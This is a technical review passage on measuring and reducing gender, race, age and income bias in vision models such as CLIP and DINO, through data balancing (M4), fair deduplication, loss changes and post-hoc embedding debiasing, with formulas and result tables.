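Enlarging SEER narrowed its group gap in face retrieval but slightly widened its regional and income gaps on Dollar Street. When Goyal and colleagues increased the model from 700 million to 10 billion parameters with the same data source, the face retrieval gap fell from 19.3 to 6.5 points. On Dollar Street, the gap between Europe and Africa rose from 18.6 to 19.7 points, and the income gap from 26.5 to 26.9. Accuracy rose slightly in Europe and barely changed in Africa.

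Model size can also change which training method looks best. In *Fairness Indicators*, self-supervised models gave the fewest harmful labels to faces when the networks had 700 million parameters. With the much smaller ResNet-50, the supervised ImageNet model became more competitive, and its rate of "human" labels was among the highest for every group.

Brinkmann and colleagues concluded that larger ViTs have weaker social associations. Their evidence is much stronger for iGPT than for MAE. Averaging the published effect sizes gives the following results:

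| Method | Small or base | Medium or large | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| MAE | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

MAE does not improve until its largest version, and about two-thirds of that improvement comes from the test of thin and fat people. Brinkmann and colleagues also reported that the direction of the biases stays fairly consistent as models grow. This holds for MAE, but 5 of iGPT's 15 scores change sign between the smallest and largest versions.

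Input resolution shows a similar pattern. BEiT's average fell from 0.82 with images 224 pixels wide to 0.69 at 512 pixels. Most of the drop came from one test, of young and old people, where the score fell from 1.59 to 0.01. Smaller patches had no consistent effect in DINO.

A controlled test of architecture would replace a convolutional network with a ViT and keep the images and objective fixed. FACET makes such tests easier for supervised models. Gustafson and colleagues chose its 52 classes from those in ImageNet-21k, so a model trained on ImageNet-21k labels needs no new classifier. They also required at least 500 training images per class, so FACET leaves out classes the models have rarely seen. A comparison of supervised models still wouldn't show how architecture affects DINO, which learns without these labels.

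The two iEAT studies hint indirectly that architecture matters for self-supervised models. Sirotkin and colleagues found that biases in contrastive ResNet-50s generally became stronger and more numerous towards the last layers, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues found that biases in discriminative ViTs became fewer. Both studies included versions of MoCo, but these differed in training settings as well as architecture, so the cause remains uncertain.

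### Training CLIP and DINO on the same images

None of these comparisons includes a caption-trained model and a DINO model trained on the same images. Liu and colleagues trained a matched pair that partly fills this gap, but on a smaller scale. Fan and colleagues (2025) trained larger DINO models, called Web-DINO, on the kind of web images normally used for CLIP. Using an identical probe to compare Web-DINO with a CLIP model of the same architecture, trained on the same images, would show the combined effect of captions and CLIP's objective on group gaps. FACET would be a useful test because Gustafson and colleagues define disparity as one group's recall (the share of a class's images that the model recognises) minus the other's, so the sign shows which group each model recognises more often.

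Text could still influence a DINO model trained on a CLIP dataset's images, because caption-based filters help determine which images the dataset contains. Comparing it with a DINO model trained on web images chosen without captions would show how much of a group gap comes from the filtering.

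## What does intervening during pre-training achieve?

Balancing CLIP's training data by gender reduces its gender biases but doesn't eliminate them. A short final phase of balanced training largely corrects CLIP's general tendency to favour one gender. Links between gender and occupation weaken more slowly, and how much they weaken depends on how long the model trains on balanced data. There is much less evidence on models trained without captions, and no published study appears to have balanced DINO's pre-training images by demographic group.

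### How M4 balances image–text data

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained over 150 CLIP models, each on one billion image–text pairs from the English part of WebLI. Some models trained on the original data and others on data balanced by Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4), an algorithm that reduces both representation bias and association bias.

M4 gives every image–text pair a weight $q$. Let $s_k$ be 1 if the pair shows group $k$ and 0 otherwise, let $\pi_k$ be the target share for that group, and let $y_r$ be 1 if the pair has label $r$, such as "pilot". The weights should satisfy two constraints for every group and label, where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_D$ are small tolerances:

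$$\left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)]\right| \le \epsilon_R, \qquad \left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r]\right| \le \epsilon_D$$

The first constraint brings the group's weighted share of the whole dataset to the target. The second does the same among pairs with label $r$. If men make up half of the dataset and half of the pilots, gender and being a pilot are uncorrelated.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 images, and the target is half men and half women. The weight is the probability of keeping an image.

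| Group | Original images | Weight | Images kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male pilots | 80 | 0.25 | 20 |
| Female pilots | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Other men | 500 | 0.8 | 400 |
| Other women | 400 | 1 | 400 |

In the original collection, 13.8% of the men and 4.8% of the women are pilots, an association bias of 9 percentage points. After balancing, the figure is 4.8% for both. Balancing shrinks the collection to 840 images, and it reduces the number of pilots from 100 to 40 because only 20 of them are women. Weights above 1 could avoid this loss by counting each female pilot several times. M4 allows such weights, but Alabdulmohsin and colleagues dropped images instead because earlier research had found that this usually works better.

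With many overlapping groups and labels, it may be impossible to satisfy every constraint. M4 therefore penalises violations and otherwise keeps the weights as even as possible:

$$\min_q\;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[u\,(q-\eta)^2\right] + V\cdot(\text{total violation}), \qquad \mathbb{E}[q]=\eta,\quad 0\le q\le Q$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of the data to keep, $u$ is the importance of a pair (for example, its image quality), $V$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Q$ is the largest weight allowed. The program processes one pair at a time and adjusts a penalty for each constraint, which makes the method practical for billions of pairs. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues kept 90% of their data, the most they could keep while still satisfying the constraints.

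M4 requires labels for which image-caption pairs show men, women and particular occupations. An image classifier labelled the pictures, and a program searched the captions for relevant words. Both sources are needed because an association can be split between them. For a surfing photograph, the classifier might detect only "sport" while the caption contains the word "man". M4 removes the correlation between every combination of image and caption labels. But if the classifier misjudges gender or occupation, some of the real correlation will remain in the data.

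Removing the correlation between gender and "pilot" may not stop the model from associating pilots with men. Cockpits look like machinery, and machinery may appear more often with men elsewhere in the data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call such intermediate objects proxies. They used a large language model to list 42 of them, including "briefcase", "computer" and "sewing". In some experiments, M4 also removed the correlation between gender and each proxy. They warned that an incomplete list can fail to reduce the indirect link and may even strengthen it.

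### Why the timing of balanced data matters

To measure representation bias, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed each model 8,000 random ImageNet pictures, most of which give no evidence of gender, and calculated how much more probability it assigned to "man" than to "woman" on average. Training on more of the original data did little to reduce this difference, but balancing the data reduced it, and adding proxies reduced it further, especially for models that had large embeddings and were trained on a lot of data.

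Some models were trained in two stages, one on balanced data and the other on the original data. The second stage had a strong effect on representation bias even when it lasted only 10% of training. A developer can therefore largely correct this bias by finishing on balanced data, but ending with unbalanced data can undo much of the benefit of earlier balanced training.

Association bias responded differently. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured it on FairFace, UTKFace and MIAP, a dataset of people in everyday scenes. For each occupation, the model chose between the occupation's name and an empty caption, and the researchers compared the average probabilities for men and women. Longer training on the original data increased the bias. The bias fell gradually as the share of training on balanced data grew, whether that data came first or last. The researchers therefore recommended balancing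 the data from the start.

One possible explanation is that a general preference for "man" over "woman" is a single tendency that a small change to the model can shift. Links between gender and occupations involve many visual features and words, so they may take longer to change. The experiments did not test this explanation.

Proxies made association bias worse, probably because the extra constraints competed with those on occupations. A developer who uses a long list of proxies may get a model that is less likely to assume someone is a man but more likely to link men with particular jobs.

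The models' ability to tell men from women did not change significantly, so balancing did not work simply by making them worse at recognizing gender. However, all these bias tests use CLIP's text encoder, so they don't show whether a linear probe on the frozen image encoder would have smaller group gaps.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues concluded that balancing must be combined with other methods. They also tested M4 on a standard dataset for predicting income from census records, where it cut the demographic parity difference between men and women from 18.6 to 9.1 points. A method that adjusts decisions after training cut the difference to 0.8 points but had a higher error rate (16.9% compared with 15.6%). Census records are very different from web images, but the result shows that balanced training data doesn't guarantee balanced predictions even on a simple task.

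### Effects on accuracy

Balancing generally improved image classification but made the model worse at retrieval, which is matching images with their captions. Both effects were statistically significant. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues traced them to a change in the subject matter of the training data. M4 had removed about 10% of all pairs but about 25% of the objects labelled "adult".

ImageNet and similar classification tests contain few labels about people, so a model can do better on them if more of its training images show other things. In COCO, a standard retrieval test, about 40% of the images have captions that mention people. To test this explanation, the researchers randomly removed image-text pairs with people in them, without balancing the data. Classification improved and retrieval declined, as they had with M4. M4 therefore reduced retrieval accuracy mainly because it left fewer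 pictures of people in the training data.

Replacing words such as "female" and "gentlemen" with neutral ones such as "person" and "people" kept those pictures in the dataset and largely avoided the change in accuracy. This approach would also remove useful information about gender, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues left a full test of it for later research.

The loss in retrieval also disappeared in a comparison of two SigLIP models. Both trained on 10 billion examples after a filter removed pairs whose captions matched their images poorly. The data for one model was also balanced with M4, using proxies.

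| Test | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Association bias, FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Association bias, UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Association bias, MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet, zero-shot accuracy | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| COCO, correct caption among top five | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| COCO, correct image among top five | 73.4% | 73.7% |

In this test of association bias, the model was shown one man and one woman and chose which had a given occupation. The score is the difference between how often it chose each gender for the most biased occupation. A score of 38.8 means it chose one gender about 69% of the time, and 29.9 means about 65%. Balancing therefore left most of the bias in place. Given the CLIP results, using M4 without proxies might have reduced it more, but the researchers did not report that comparison for SigLIP.

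The accuracy gains are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. The SigLIP models also differed from the CLIP models in their loss, data filter and training length, so any of these could explain why retrieval no longer got worse.

Google DeepMind later used M4's filtering for its released *SigLIP 2* models. The filtering may explain part of their much lower representation bias, but their training also included writing captions, added DINO-style losses towards the end, and drew 10% of its data from non-English web pages, a mixture Pouget and colleagues had recommended.

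### How removing duplicates can thin out minority groups

Developers often remove near-duplicate images to save computation. *SemDeDup*, a widely used method, can halve a dataset with little loss of accuracy. It removes copies of the same picture as well as different pictures with nearly the same content, such as photographs of one object from different angles.

Removing near-duplicate images can change the mix of people in a dataset. Suppose a dataset has 80 photographs of male doctors and 20 of female doctors. If deduplication groups the men's photographs into 40 sets and the women's into 5, and keeps one photograph from each set, the share of women falls from 20% to 11%. This could happen because the women's photographs are more repetitive or because the embedding model is worse at telling them apart.

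Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *FairDeDup*, proposed a modification that takes groups of people into account:

1. A pre-trained CLIP model embeds every image. A clustering algorithm sorts the images into 50,000 clusters, so that the program only has to compare images within the same cluster.
2. The user lists the groups that should remain in the data. Slyman and colleagues used 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. CLIP embeds three captions for each group, and their average becomes the group's prototype.
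3. Within a cluster, the program picks an image at random and finds all the images that are nearly identical to it in embedding space. The threshold determines how much of the dataset remains, which was half in this study.
4. The program checks which prototype is least similar, on average, to the images it has already kept from the cluster. From the new set of duplicates, it keeps the image closest to that prototype and discards the rest.
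5. It updates the averages and repeats the process until it has covered every image in the cluster.

SemDeDup differs mainly in the fourth step, where it keeps the image farthest from the centre of the cluster. Suppose FairDeDup is processing a cluster of doctors, and the images kept so far have an average similarity of 0.24 to "man" and 0.20 to "woman". From the next set of duplicates, it keeps the image most similar to "woman". Because FairDeDup averages each cluster separately, it cannot make up for a lack of female doctors by keeping more female nurses.

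The method can't do much if the clustering algorithm puts male and female doctors in different clusters. It also relies on how CLIP represents each group's appearance. Some captions may have lower similarities to images in general, so the method could wrongly flag a group as under-represented because of a caption's wording.

Slyman and colleagues ran both methods on FACET images to see how the mix of people changed. Women and people with other non-masculine gender labels made up 32.9% of the original images, 31.9% after SemDeDup and 32.3% after FairDeDup. The changes for skin tone and age were similarly small, and FairDeDup recovered part of the loss each time. The difference between the methods was statistically significant for all three attributes.

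They also trained a CLIP ViT-B/16 on the full LAION-400M dataset and on each of the two reduced versions. The next table shows differences in FACET recall, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is the average over occupations and other classes, and the second is for the worst class.

| Groups compared | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine presentation | 10.4 / 30.3 | 11.3 / 34.6 | 10.9 / 29.8 |
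| Lighter and darker skin | 10.0 / 35.4 | 11.2 / 34.2 | 10.5 / 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger | 6.3 / 26.8 | 5.9 / 23.0 | 7.5 / 22.5 |
| Middle-aged and older | 9.8 / 25.2 | 9.6 / 24.8 | 8.7 / 15.3 |

FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup on seven of the eight measures, but most of the benefit was in the worst class. Averaged over the four comparisons, the worst-class gap was 24.9 points with FairDeDup and 29.2 with SemDeDup, while the mean gap was nearly the same, at 9.4 and 9.5. The worst-class figures are less reliable because some classes had as few as 25 people in a group.

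Image search gave similar results. Slyman and colleagues searched FairFace with 240 captions such as "A photo of a smart person" and compared each group's share of the top 1,000 results with its share of the dataset. The most over-represented gender appeared about 13% more often than expected from its share of the dataset with the full training data, 17% with SemDeDup and 13% with FairDeDup. For race, the figures were 54% with the full data, 49% with SemDeDup and 45% with FairDeDup. But FairDeDup did worst for age, at 34%, compared with 27% for the full data and 25% for SemDeDup. The abstract describes the improvement over SemDeDup as consistent, but the age results are an exception.

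Models trained on either reduced dataset came within 0.8 points of the full-data model's accuracy on the six main benchmarks. Comparing SemDeDup with FairDeDup is more informative than comparing either with the full-data model, because the full-data model trained for about twice as many steps. Slyman and colleagues did not report repeated training runs, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance.

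DINOv2's developers also removed near-duplicates from their web images, so the same problem could arise there. FairDeDup could be applied to such a dataset, with prototypes drawn from example images instead of captions, but the study tested only CLIP models with text prototypes.

### Why CLIP tolerates imbalanced data

Even without balancing, CLIP is less sensitive than an ordinary supervised classifier to how often each class of object appears in its training data. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) investigated why. They trained both kinds of model on the same captioned ImageNet pictures. The rank correlation between class frequency and accuracy was 0.52 for the supervised model and 0.28 for CLIP. The correlation between class frequency and how often the model predicted each class was 0.57 for the supervised model and 0.08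 for CLIP.

Much of the difference comes from the alternatives each model has to reject during training. A supervised ImageNet classifier chooses among all 1,000 classes at every step, so rare classes always compete with common ones. CLIP only has to pick the right caption from the current batch. A batch of 1,024 of these images contains about 600 classes, and the selection changes from batch to batch. Web data covers far more than 1,000 kinds of things, so each batch contains an even smaller fraction of them. A rare class therefore competes less constantly with common ones.

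Wen and colleagues tested this idea by giving the supervised model a smaller, random set of classes at each step. Its predictions became much less biased towards common classes, and sets of about 100 classes worked best on this dataset. More descriptive captions and larger datasets also made CLIP more robust. But rare classes still had lower accuracy on average, even in models trained on LAION-2B.

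DINO has a similar weakness to the supervised classifier. The last layer of its projection head contains a vector, called a prototype, for each of its $K$ outputs. On imbalanced data, many of these prototypes may become nearly identical. Wen and colleagues therefore changed the loss so that each batch used only a random subset $S$ of the prototypes:

$$P(x)^{(k)} = \frac{e^{g(x)^{(k)}/\tau}}{\sum_{j\in S} e^{g(x)^{(j)}/\tau}}, \qquad k \in S$$

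The student and teacher use the same subset within a batch and switch to a new one for the next batch. The table shows the average linear-probe score across 12 datasets for a ResNet-50 trained with DINO. LAIONet is a highly imbalanced set of 3.26 million LAION-400M images that match ImageNet classes.

| Training images | Prototypes in total | Prototypes per batch | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
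| ImageNet | 65,536 | 65,536 | 60.8 |
| LAIONet | 65,536 | 65,536 | 56.7 |
| LAIONet | 16,384 | 16,384 | 57.1 |
| LAIONet | 65,536 | 16,384 | 60.0 |

Random subsets recovered 3.3 of the 4.1 points lost by moving from ImageNet to web images. Simply giving DINO fewer prototypes had little effect, so the benefit comes from changing the subset.

Wen and colleagues studied imbalance between classes of objects, not groups of people, and their DINO test measured only average accuracy. Random subsets might help DINO learn about a rare type of stove, but they don't change which things appear together in the images, so there is no reason to expect the link between men and pilots to disappear.

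### Matching groups in image-only training

The nearest equivalent to M4 for image-only models changes the loss instead of the data. *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (Nicollier, Pic and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method that, like DINO, trains a network to produce similar outputs for different crops of an image. To prevent collapse, the method also spreads the outputs evenly over a sphere. But the outputs can be evenly spread overall even if those for men fill one half of the sphere and those for women the other, which would make gender easy to read from the embedding.

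Their method, called UOW, requires each group to spread over the whole sphere. If $X_b$ is the distribution of outputs for group $b$, $X$ the distribution for all images, $Y$ the target distribution and $D$ a measure of the distance between distributions, the loss is

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{views}} + \lambda\left[(1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B} D(X_b, Y) + \alpha\, D(X, Y)\right]$$

The first term makes different crops of an image agree. The sum matches each of the $|B|$ groups to the target. The last term matches all images together to the target, which helps when a batch contains few images from some groups. The settings $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ balance the terms. If every group matched the target exactly, the output would contain no information about group membership.

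Nicollier and colleagues froze the resulting encoders and trained a linear classifier on top. The table compares UOW with the same method without group matching.

| Task and sensitive attribute | Equalized odds difference, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA "attractive", gender | 31.4 → 6.5 | 80.1% → 75.7% |
| CelebA "big nose", gender | 27.0 → 3.6 | 82.2% → 81.5% |
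| Waterbirds, background | 52.6 → 8.1 | 73.4% → 78.3% |

Correcting for one attribute did little to reduce the disparity in another. On the "attractive" task, matching men and women reduced the gap between younger and older people only from 20.1 to 17.9 points. Matching all four combinations of gender and age reduced the gender gap to 13.3 points and the age gap to 11.5, with an accuracy of 75.2%. The number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added, and rare combinations may have too few images per batch.

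In a separate experiment, Nicollier and colleagues trained a small ResNet-18 on CelebA from random weights. After 49 passes over the data, its accuracy on the "attractive" task was 72.0% and its equalized odds difference was 3.2 points. After 200 passes, accuracy rose to 75.8%, but the difference grew to 31.7 points, about the same as in the main experiment without group matching. One possible cause is that the loss acts on the output of the projection head, which users discard after training. The encoder can keep information about gender as long as the projection head removes it. DINO also applies its loss after a projection head, so a group term added there could fail in the same way.

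A developer could stop training early, but choosing the right moment requires labels for both the group and the task. A general-purpose backbone has no single task, and a stopping point that works for one task may be wrong for another. The method also requires a group label for every training image, which is a serious obstacle for collections such as DINOv3's 1.7 billion Instagram images. Nicollier and colleagues applied UOW to a DINOv3 network, but the groups in that test were patterns engraved on metal, not people.

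Developers can also balance data by generating synthetic images, since they can choose how many to make for each group. For disease classifiers, *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) found that pre-training on balanced synthetic images and then fine-tuning on real ones improved fairness much more than rebalancing the real images. Pre-training on 40,000 synthetic images and then fine-tuning on 585 real ones also worked better than mixing the same synthetic images with 500 real ones in a single run. The benefit remained after the final stage on real data, whereas CLIP's representation bias depended heavily on the data it was trained on last. However, the final stage in the synthetic-image study was very small, and the models and tasks were quite different from CLIP's.

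### Who can change pre-training?

Calculating the balanced weights or choosing which duplicates to keep takes little computation compared with training. FairDeDup's selection step took about an hour on a machine with 32 processors, while training each CLIP model required 80 to 120 A100 graphics processors. Developers who already remove duplicates can add FairDeDup with almost no extra computation. M4 needs labels for the whole dataset, but if the developer has to retrain an existing model, that takes more resources than the labeling.

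A typical run by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues took 1.3 days on 64 of Google's TPU v2 chips, or about 2,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 150 models would take around 300,000 chip-hours. These models were small by current standards: *SigLIP 2* trained on 40 billion examples, 40 times as many as they did, with up to 2,048 newer chips. Few organisations outside the large laboratories can repeat a run of that size on several versions of the data, which may be why controlled studies mostly use smaller models.

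Access to the data is as much of a barrier as computing power. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training pairs, so outsiders can't rebalance them and retrain the model. They can do this with LAION or DataComp if they have enough computing time. SynthFairCLIP, a research project with an allocation on the publicly funded MareNostrum 5 supercomputer, combines DataComp images with synthetic ones to balance demographic groups across professions and activities. The project releases the resulting CLIP models.

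People who only have a finished CLIP model can continue its original training on balanced image–text pairs, which differs from fine-tuning it for a particular task. The timing results suggest that a short run of this training would reduce representation bias but leave most of the association bias.

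## Can group information be removed from frozen embeddings?

Developers who can't retrain a backbone can still change the embeddings it produces. This approach, called post-hoc debiasing, can make a linear classifier rely much less on gender, and it has worked on both CLIP and DINO backbones, but it usually doesn't erase the information. In one test on debiased CLIP embeddings, a linear probe identified gender with 50–64% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, but a small neural network reached 89–97%.

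### Projecting out a direction

The simplest form of post-hoc debiasing is projection. Let $a$ be the vector from the average embedding of women to the average embedding of men. Projection subtracts from each embedding $x$ the part that lies along $a$:

$$x' = x - \frac{x\cdot a}{a\cdot a}\,a$$

Now $x'\cdot a = 0$ for every image, so a linear classifier can't use that direction. To remove several directions at once, a developer puts them in the columns of a matrix $A$ and multiplies each embedding by

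$$P = I - A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

Projection removes some of the separation between a task's classes unless the group direction is at right angles to the direction that separates them. For example, if embeddings have two coordinates, the first of which is the gender direction, and the average doctor and the average nurse differ by (0.8, 0.6), the classes are a distance of 1 apart. Projection sets the first coordinate to zero, which leaves a difference of (0, 0.6) and brings the classes 40% closer together. If individual images scatter around each average with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both directions, the best possible accuracy falls from 95% to 84%. If the classes had differed by (1, 0), projection would have made them indistinguishable.

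Some of that accuracy may be worth losing. If the average doctor embedding lies towards the male side only because most doctors in the photographs are men, using the first coordinate improves accuracy on male doctors but reduces it on female doctors. But if the same direction also contains real evidence about the job, such as equipment or clothing, projection removes that evidence too.

With zero-shot CLIP, a developer can project either the image embedding $x$ or the class text embedding $w$. Because $P$ is symmetric, $w\cdot(Px) = (Pw)\cdot x$, so both choices give the same scores, apart from differences caused by rescaling vectors to length 1. A linear probe has no class texts, so its developer has to change the image embeddings.

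The main methods differ in how they find what to remove, and this determines whether they can work with DINO.

| Method | Source of information about what to remove | Usable with DINO? |
|---|---|---|
| Biased prompts | Texts that name the groups | No |
| Closed-form method | Texts written by a language model | No |
| Prompt arrays | Images with group labels, used to train text prompts | No |
| FairerCLIP | Images, and prompts that name the attribute | Only its independence penalty |
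| Fair PCA, CLIP-clip, SFID | Images with group labels | Yes, in principle |
| *FairSplit* | Images with group and task labels | Yes, tested on DINOv2 |
| Pair separation | Images with task labels | Yes, tested on DINOv3 |

### Finding the direction with text

CLIP's text encoder can provide a group direction in the embedding space without labelled images. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) embeds phrases such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" and projects them out of the class text embeddings.

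A few phrases may describe a group poorly, so they added a calibration step. It uses pairs of prompts that should mean the same once gender is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". Subtracting one embedding from the other in each of $n$ pairs gives the columns of a matrix $D$. If $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, the calibrated matrix is

$$P^{*} = P\left(I + \tfrac{\lambda}{n}\,D D^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

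The term in brackets shrinks the directions in which the paired prompts differ most. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the bird and hair-colour tasks.

| Backbone and dataset | Original CLIP | Plain projection | Calibrated projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 39.6% | 48.1% | 74.0% |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 75.9% | 61.4% | 82.2% |
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 45.3% | 61.4% | 68.8% |
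| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 72.8% | 71.1% | 76.1% |

Plain projection lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA, while the calibrated version raised it in all four tests. One of the plain-projection results may be a copying error, since the two entries of 61.4% also have identical average accuracies in the paper. The benefit doesn't extend to every CLIP model and test. In Al Sahili and colleagues' comparison, calibrated projection reduced gender skew in one OpenAI model and increased it in another.

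Prompt arrays, which Berg and colleagues introduced in 2022, also change only the text. They add trainable prompts to queries such as "a photo of a smart person". A second network predicts the group from the similarity between the query and each image, and training adjusts the prompts until those predictions fail. A separate loss keeps images close to their captions so the embeddings remain useful.

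### Finding the direction with labelled images

Fair PCA learns from image embeddings and group labels, so it needs no text encoder. It projects the embeddings to keep as much of the variation between images as possible while making every linear function of the projected embedding uncorrelated with the group. For two groups, this constraint is equivalent to making their average embeddings equal, so the method has to remove only one direction. For FairFace's seven race groups, it has to remove at most six.

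CLIP-clip deletes the individual embedding dimensions that have the highest mutual information with gender. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision*, compared fair PCA, CLIP-clip and prompt arrays. CLIP-clip and prompt arrays were the only two published methods they knew of that were designed to make CLIP fairer, while fair PCA was a general technique that they adapted. In zero-shot tests with pairs such as "doctor" and "nurse", fair PCA reduced demographic parity differences for both gender and race. CLIP-clip also did, but only by deleting many dimensions, which reduced accuracy on tasks unrelated to people. The next table shows this loss of accuracy for a ViT-B/32 after gender debiasing.

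| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on photographs of food |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Fair PCA | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| CLIP-clip, 400 of 512 dimensions kept | 54.4% | 79.2% |
| CLIP-clip, 256 of 512 dimensions kept | 37.1% | 67.6% |

A likely reason is that CLIP spreads gender across many dimensions that also carry other information. Fair PCA can remove one combination of these dimensions, whereas CLIP-clip has to discard entire dimensions. Prompt arrays lowered accuracy only slightly but also reduced bias the least, possibly because the released version put too much weight on preserving the original embeddings.

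Fair PCA worked about as well when CLIP predicted the gender labels used for training, which makes it practical where nobody has labelled the images. Ali and colleagues found that men and women had statistically similar average scores for most queries after fair PCA, but the top few search results could still favour one group. A simpler approach worked very well for searches, which was to run each query once with "female" and once with "male" and take half the results from each.

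SFID and FairerCLIP came later. Like CLIP-clip, SFID assumes that certain dimensions carry the bias. It finds these dimensions by training a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, and replaces their values with neutral ones instead of deleting them. SFID needs only image embeddings and group labels, so it could run on DINO.

FairerCLIP trains new functions on top of both encoders. It penalises statistical dependence between the output and the group while preserving dependence on the task label. These functions are non-linear, so they can capture patterns that fair PCA misses. The penalty could apply to any image embedding, but the published method also uses prompts that name the attribute.

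### The closed-form method

Lian, Hu and colleagues (March 2026) argued in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* that projecting out whole prompts removes too much, because the embedding of "a photo of a male doctor" contains "doctor" as well as "male". They removed only the differences between prompts for different groups, in which the shared content largely cancels out. They averaged the embeddings of several versions of each prompt, which a language model wrote using words such as "man" and "masculine".

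Their method also stops short of full removal. It splits an embedding into a part of length $e_\parallel$ along the group directions and a remainder of length $e_\perp$. The new embedding has a group part of length $\alpha$:

$$u = \alpha\,\hat{e}_\parallel + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\hat{e}_\perp$$

The hats mark vectors of length 1. A smaller $\alpha$ removes more group information but moves the embedding further from the original. The formula for $\alpha$ balances the two, so that the remaining group part and the change to the embedding are the same fraction of their largest possible values:

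$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{E - e_\perp\sqrt{E^2 - e_\parallel^2}}{E^2 + e_\perp^2}, \qquad E = e_\parallel + \frac{1-e_\perp}{e_\parallel}$$

For an embedding with $e_\parallel = 0.6$ and $e_\perp = 0.8$, this gives $\alpha^{*} \approx 0.24$, so about 40% of the group part stays in the embedding by design.

The method needs no training and no labelled images. Lian and colleagues compared it with SFID, FairerCLIP and others on CLIP ViT-L/14. In the table, a gap is a difference in true-positive rates. Skew measures, on a logarithmic scale, how over-represented the most favoured group is among the top 1,000 search results.

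| Test | Original CLIP | SFID | FairerCLIP | Closed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACET, average gender gap | 8.9 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| FACET, gender gap in the worst class | 49.8 | 49.8 | 50.1 | 47.5 |
| CelebA, gap between gender and age groups in the worst class | 45.0 | 41.6 | 41.4 | 40.1 |
| Flickr30K search, gender skew | 20.3 | 13.6 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| Flickr30K search, correct image in top five | 91.0% | 86.8% | 87.9% | 90.4% |

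The closed-form method nearly halved gender skew in search, with little loss of accuracy. It did much less for classification, where a gap of 47.5 points remained in FACET's worst class. SFID and FairerCLIP slightly widened the average gap on FACET. Lian and colleagues attributed such results to training on close-up faces, which look very different from FACET's photographs of whole people. The comparison did not include Fair PCA.

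Debiasing both images and text worked better than debiasing either alone. On CelebA, the worst-class gap was 41.7 points with only the images debiased, 41.1 with only the text and 40.1 with both. The effect is cumulative because this method leaves some group information in whichever embeddings it debiases. With full projection, debiasing the second set would add almost nothing. The method's mathematical guarantee limits how far embeddings move but does not cover accuracy on any particular task.

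### Does linear removal suit DINO?

Subtracting a direction works best when a model represents a scene as a sum of separate parts. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested how closely models do this by pasting objects onto backgrounds to make 300,000 composite images. They added each object's embedding to its background's embedding and compared the sum with the composite's embedding. The average cosine similarity was 0.90 for SigLIP 2, 0.81 for CLIP and 0.64 for DINOv2, all at the ViT-L size.

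DINOv2 may therefore combine objects and backgrounds less additively, which would make a simple subtraction less effective. But CLIP-style embeddings of natural images all point in broadly similar directions, and this alone raises their scores. The test also covered only objects and backgrounds, so it doesn't show how either family represents gender or age.

### How *FairSplit* divides the embedding

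*FairSplit* avoids the need for additive embeddings by training a small network to map the frozen backbone's features to 256 new dimensions. During training, it sorts these dimensions into a Fair Space and a Sensitive Space, and the classifier uses only the Fair Space.

To sort dimension $j$, the program compares how much its values vary within each task class, $V_j^{(y)}$, and within each group, $V_j^{(s)}$:

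$$b_j = \frac{V_j^{(s)}}{V_j^{(y)} + V_j^{(s)}}$$

A dimension goes into the Fair Space if a running average of $b_j$ is above 0.5. Suppose the task is to recognise smiles. If smiling faces have similar values in a dimension but men's values vary widely, that dimension carries more information about smiling than about gender, so it belongs in the Fair Space.

The network learns to make this division cleaner. Its loss combines classification error, a term that reduces the two kinds of variance, and a pair of terms based on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence:

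$$L = L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{variance}} + \rho_f\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z_f, S) - \rho_s\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z_s, S)$$

$Z_f$ and $Z_s$ are the Fair Space and the Sensitive Space, $S$ is the group, and $\rho_f$ and $\rho_s$ are weights. The HSIC terms push group information out of the Fair Space and into the Sensitive Space. Having a separate space for this information seems to help. For a ResNet-18 trained to predict "attractive" on CelebA, penalising dependence across the whole embedding cut the demographic parity difference from 52.8 to 26.6 points, and the full method cut it to 18.3.

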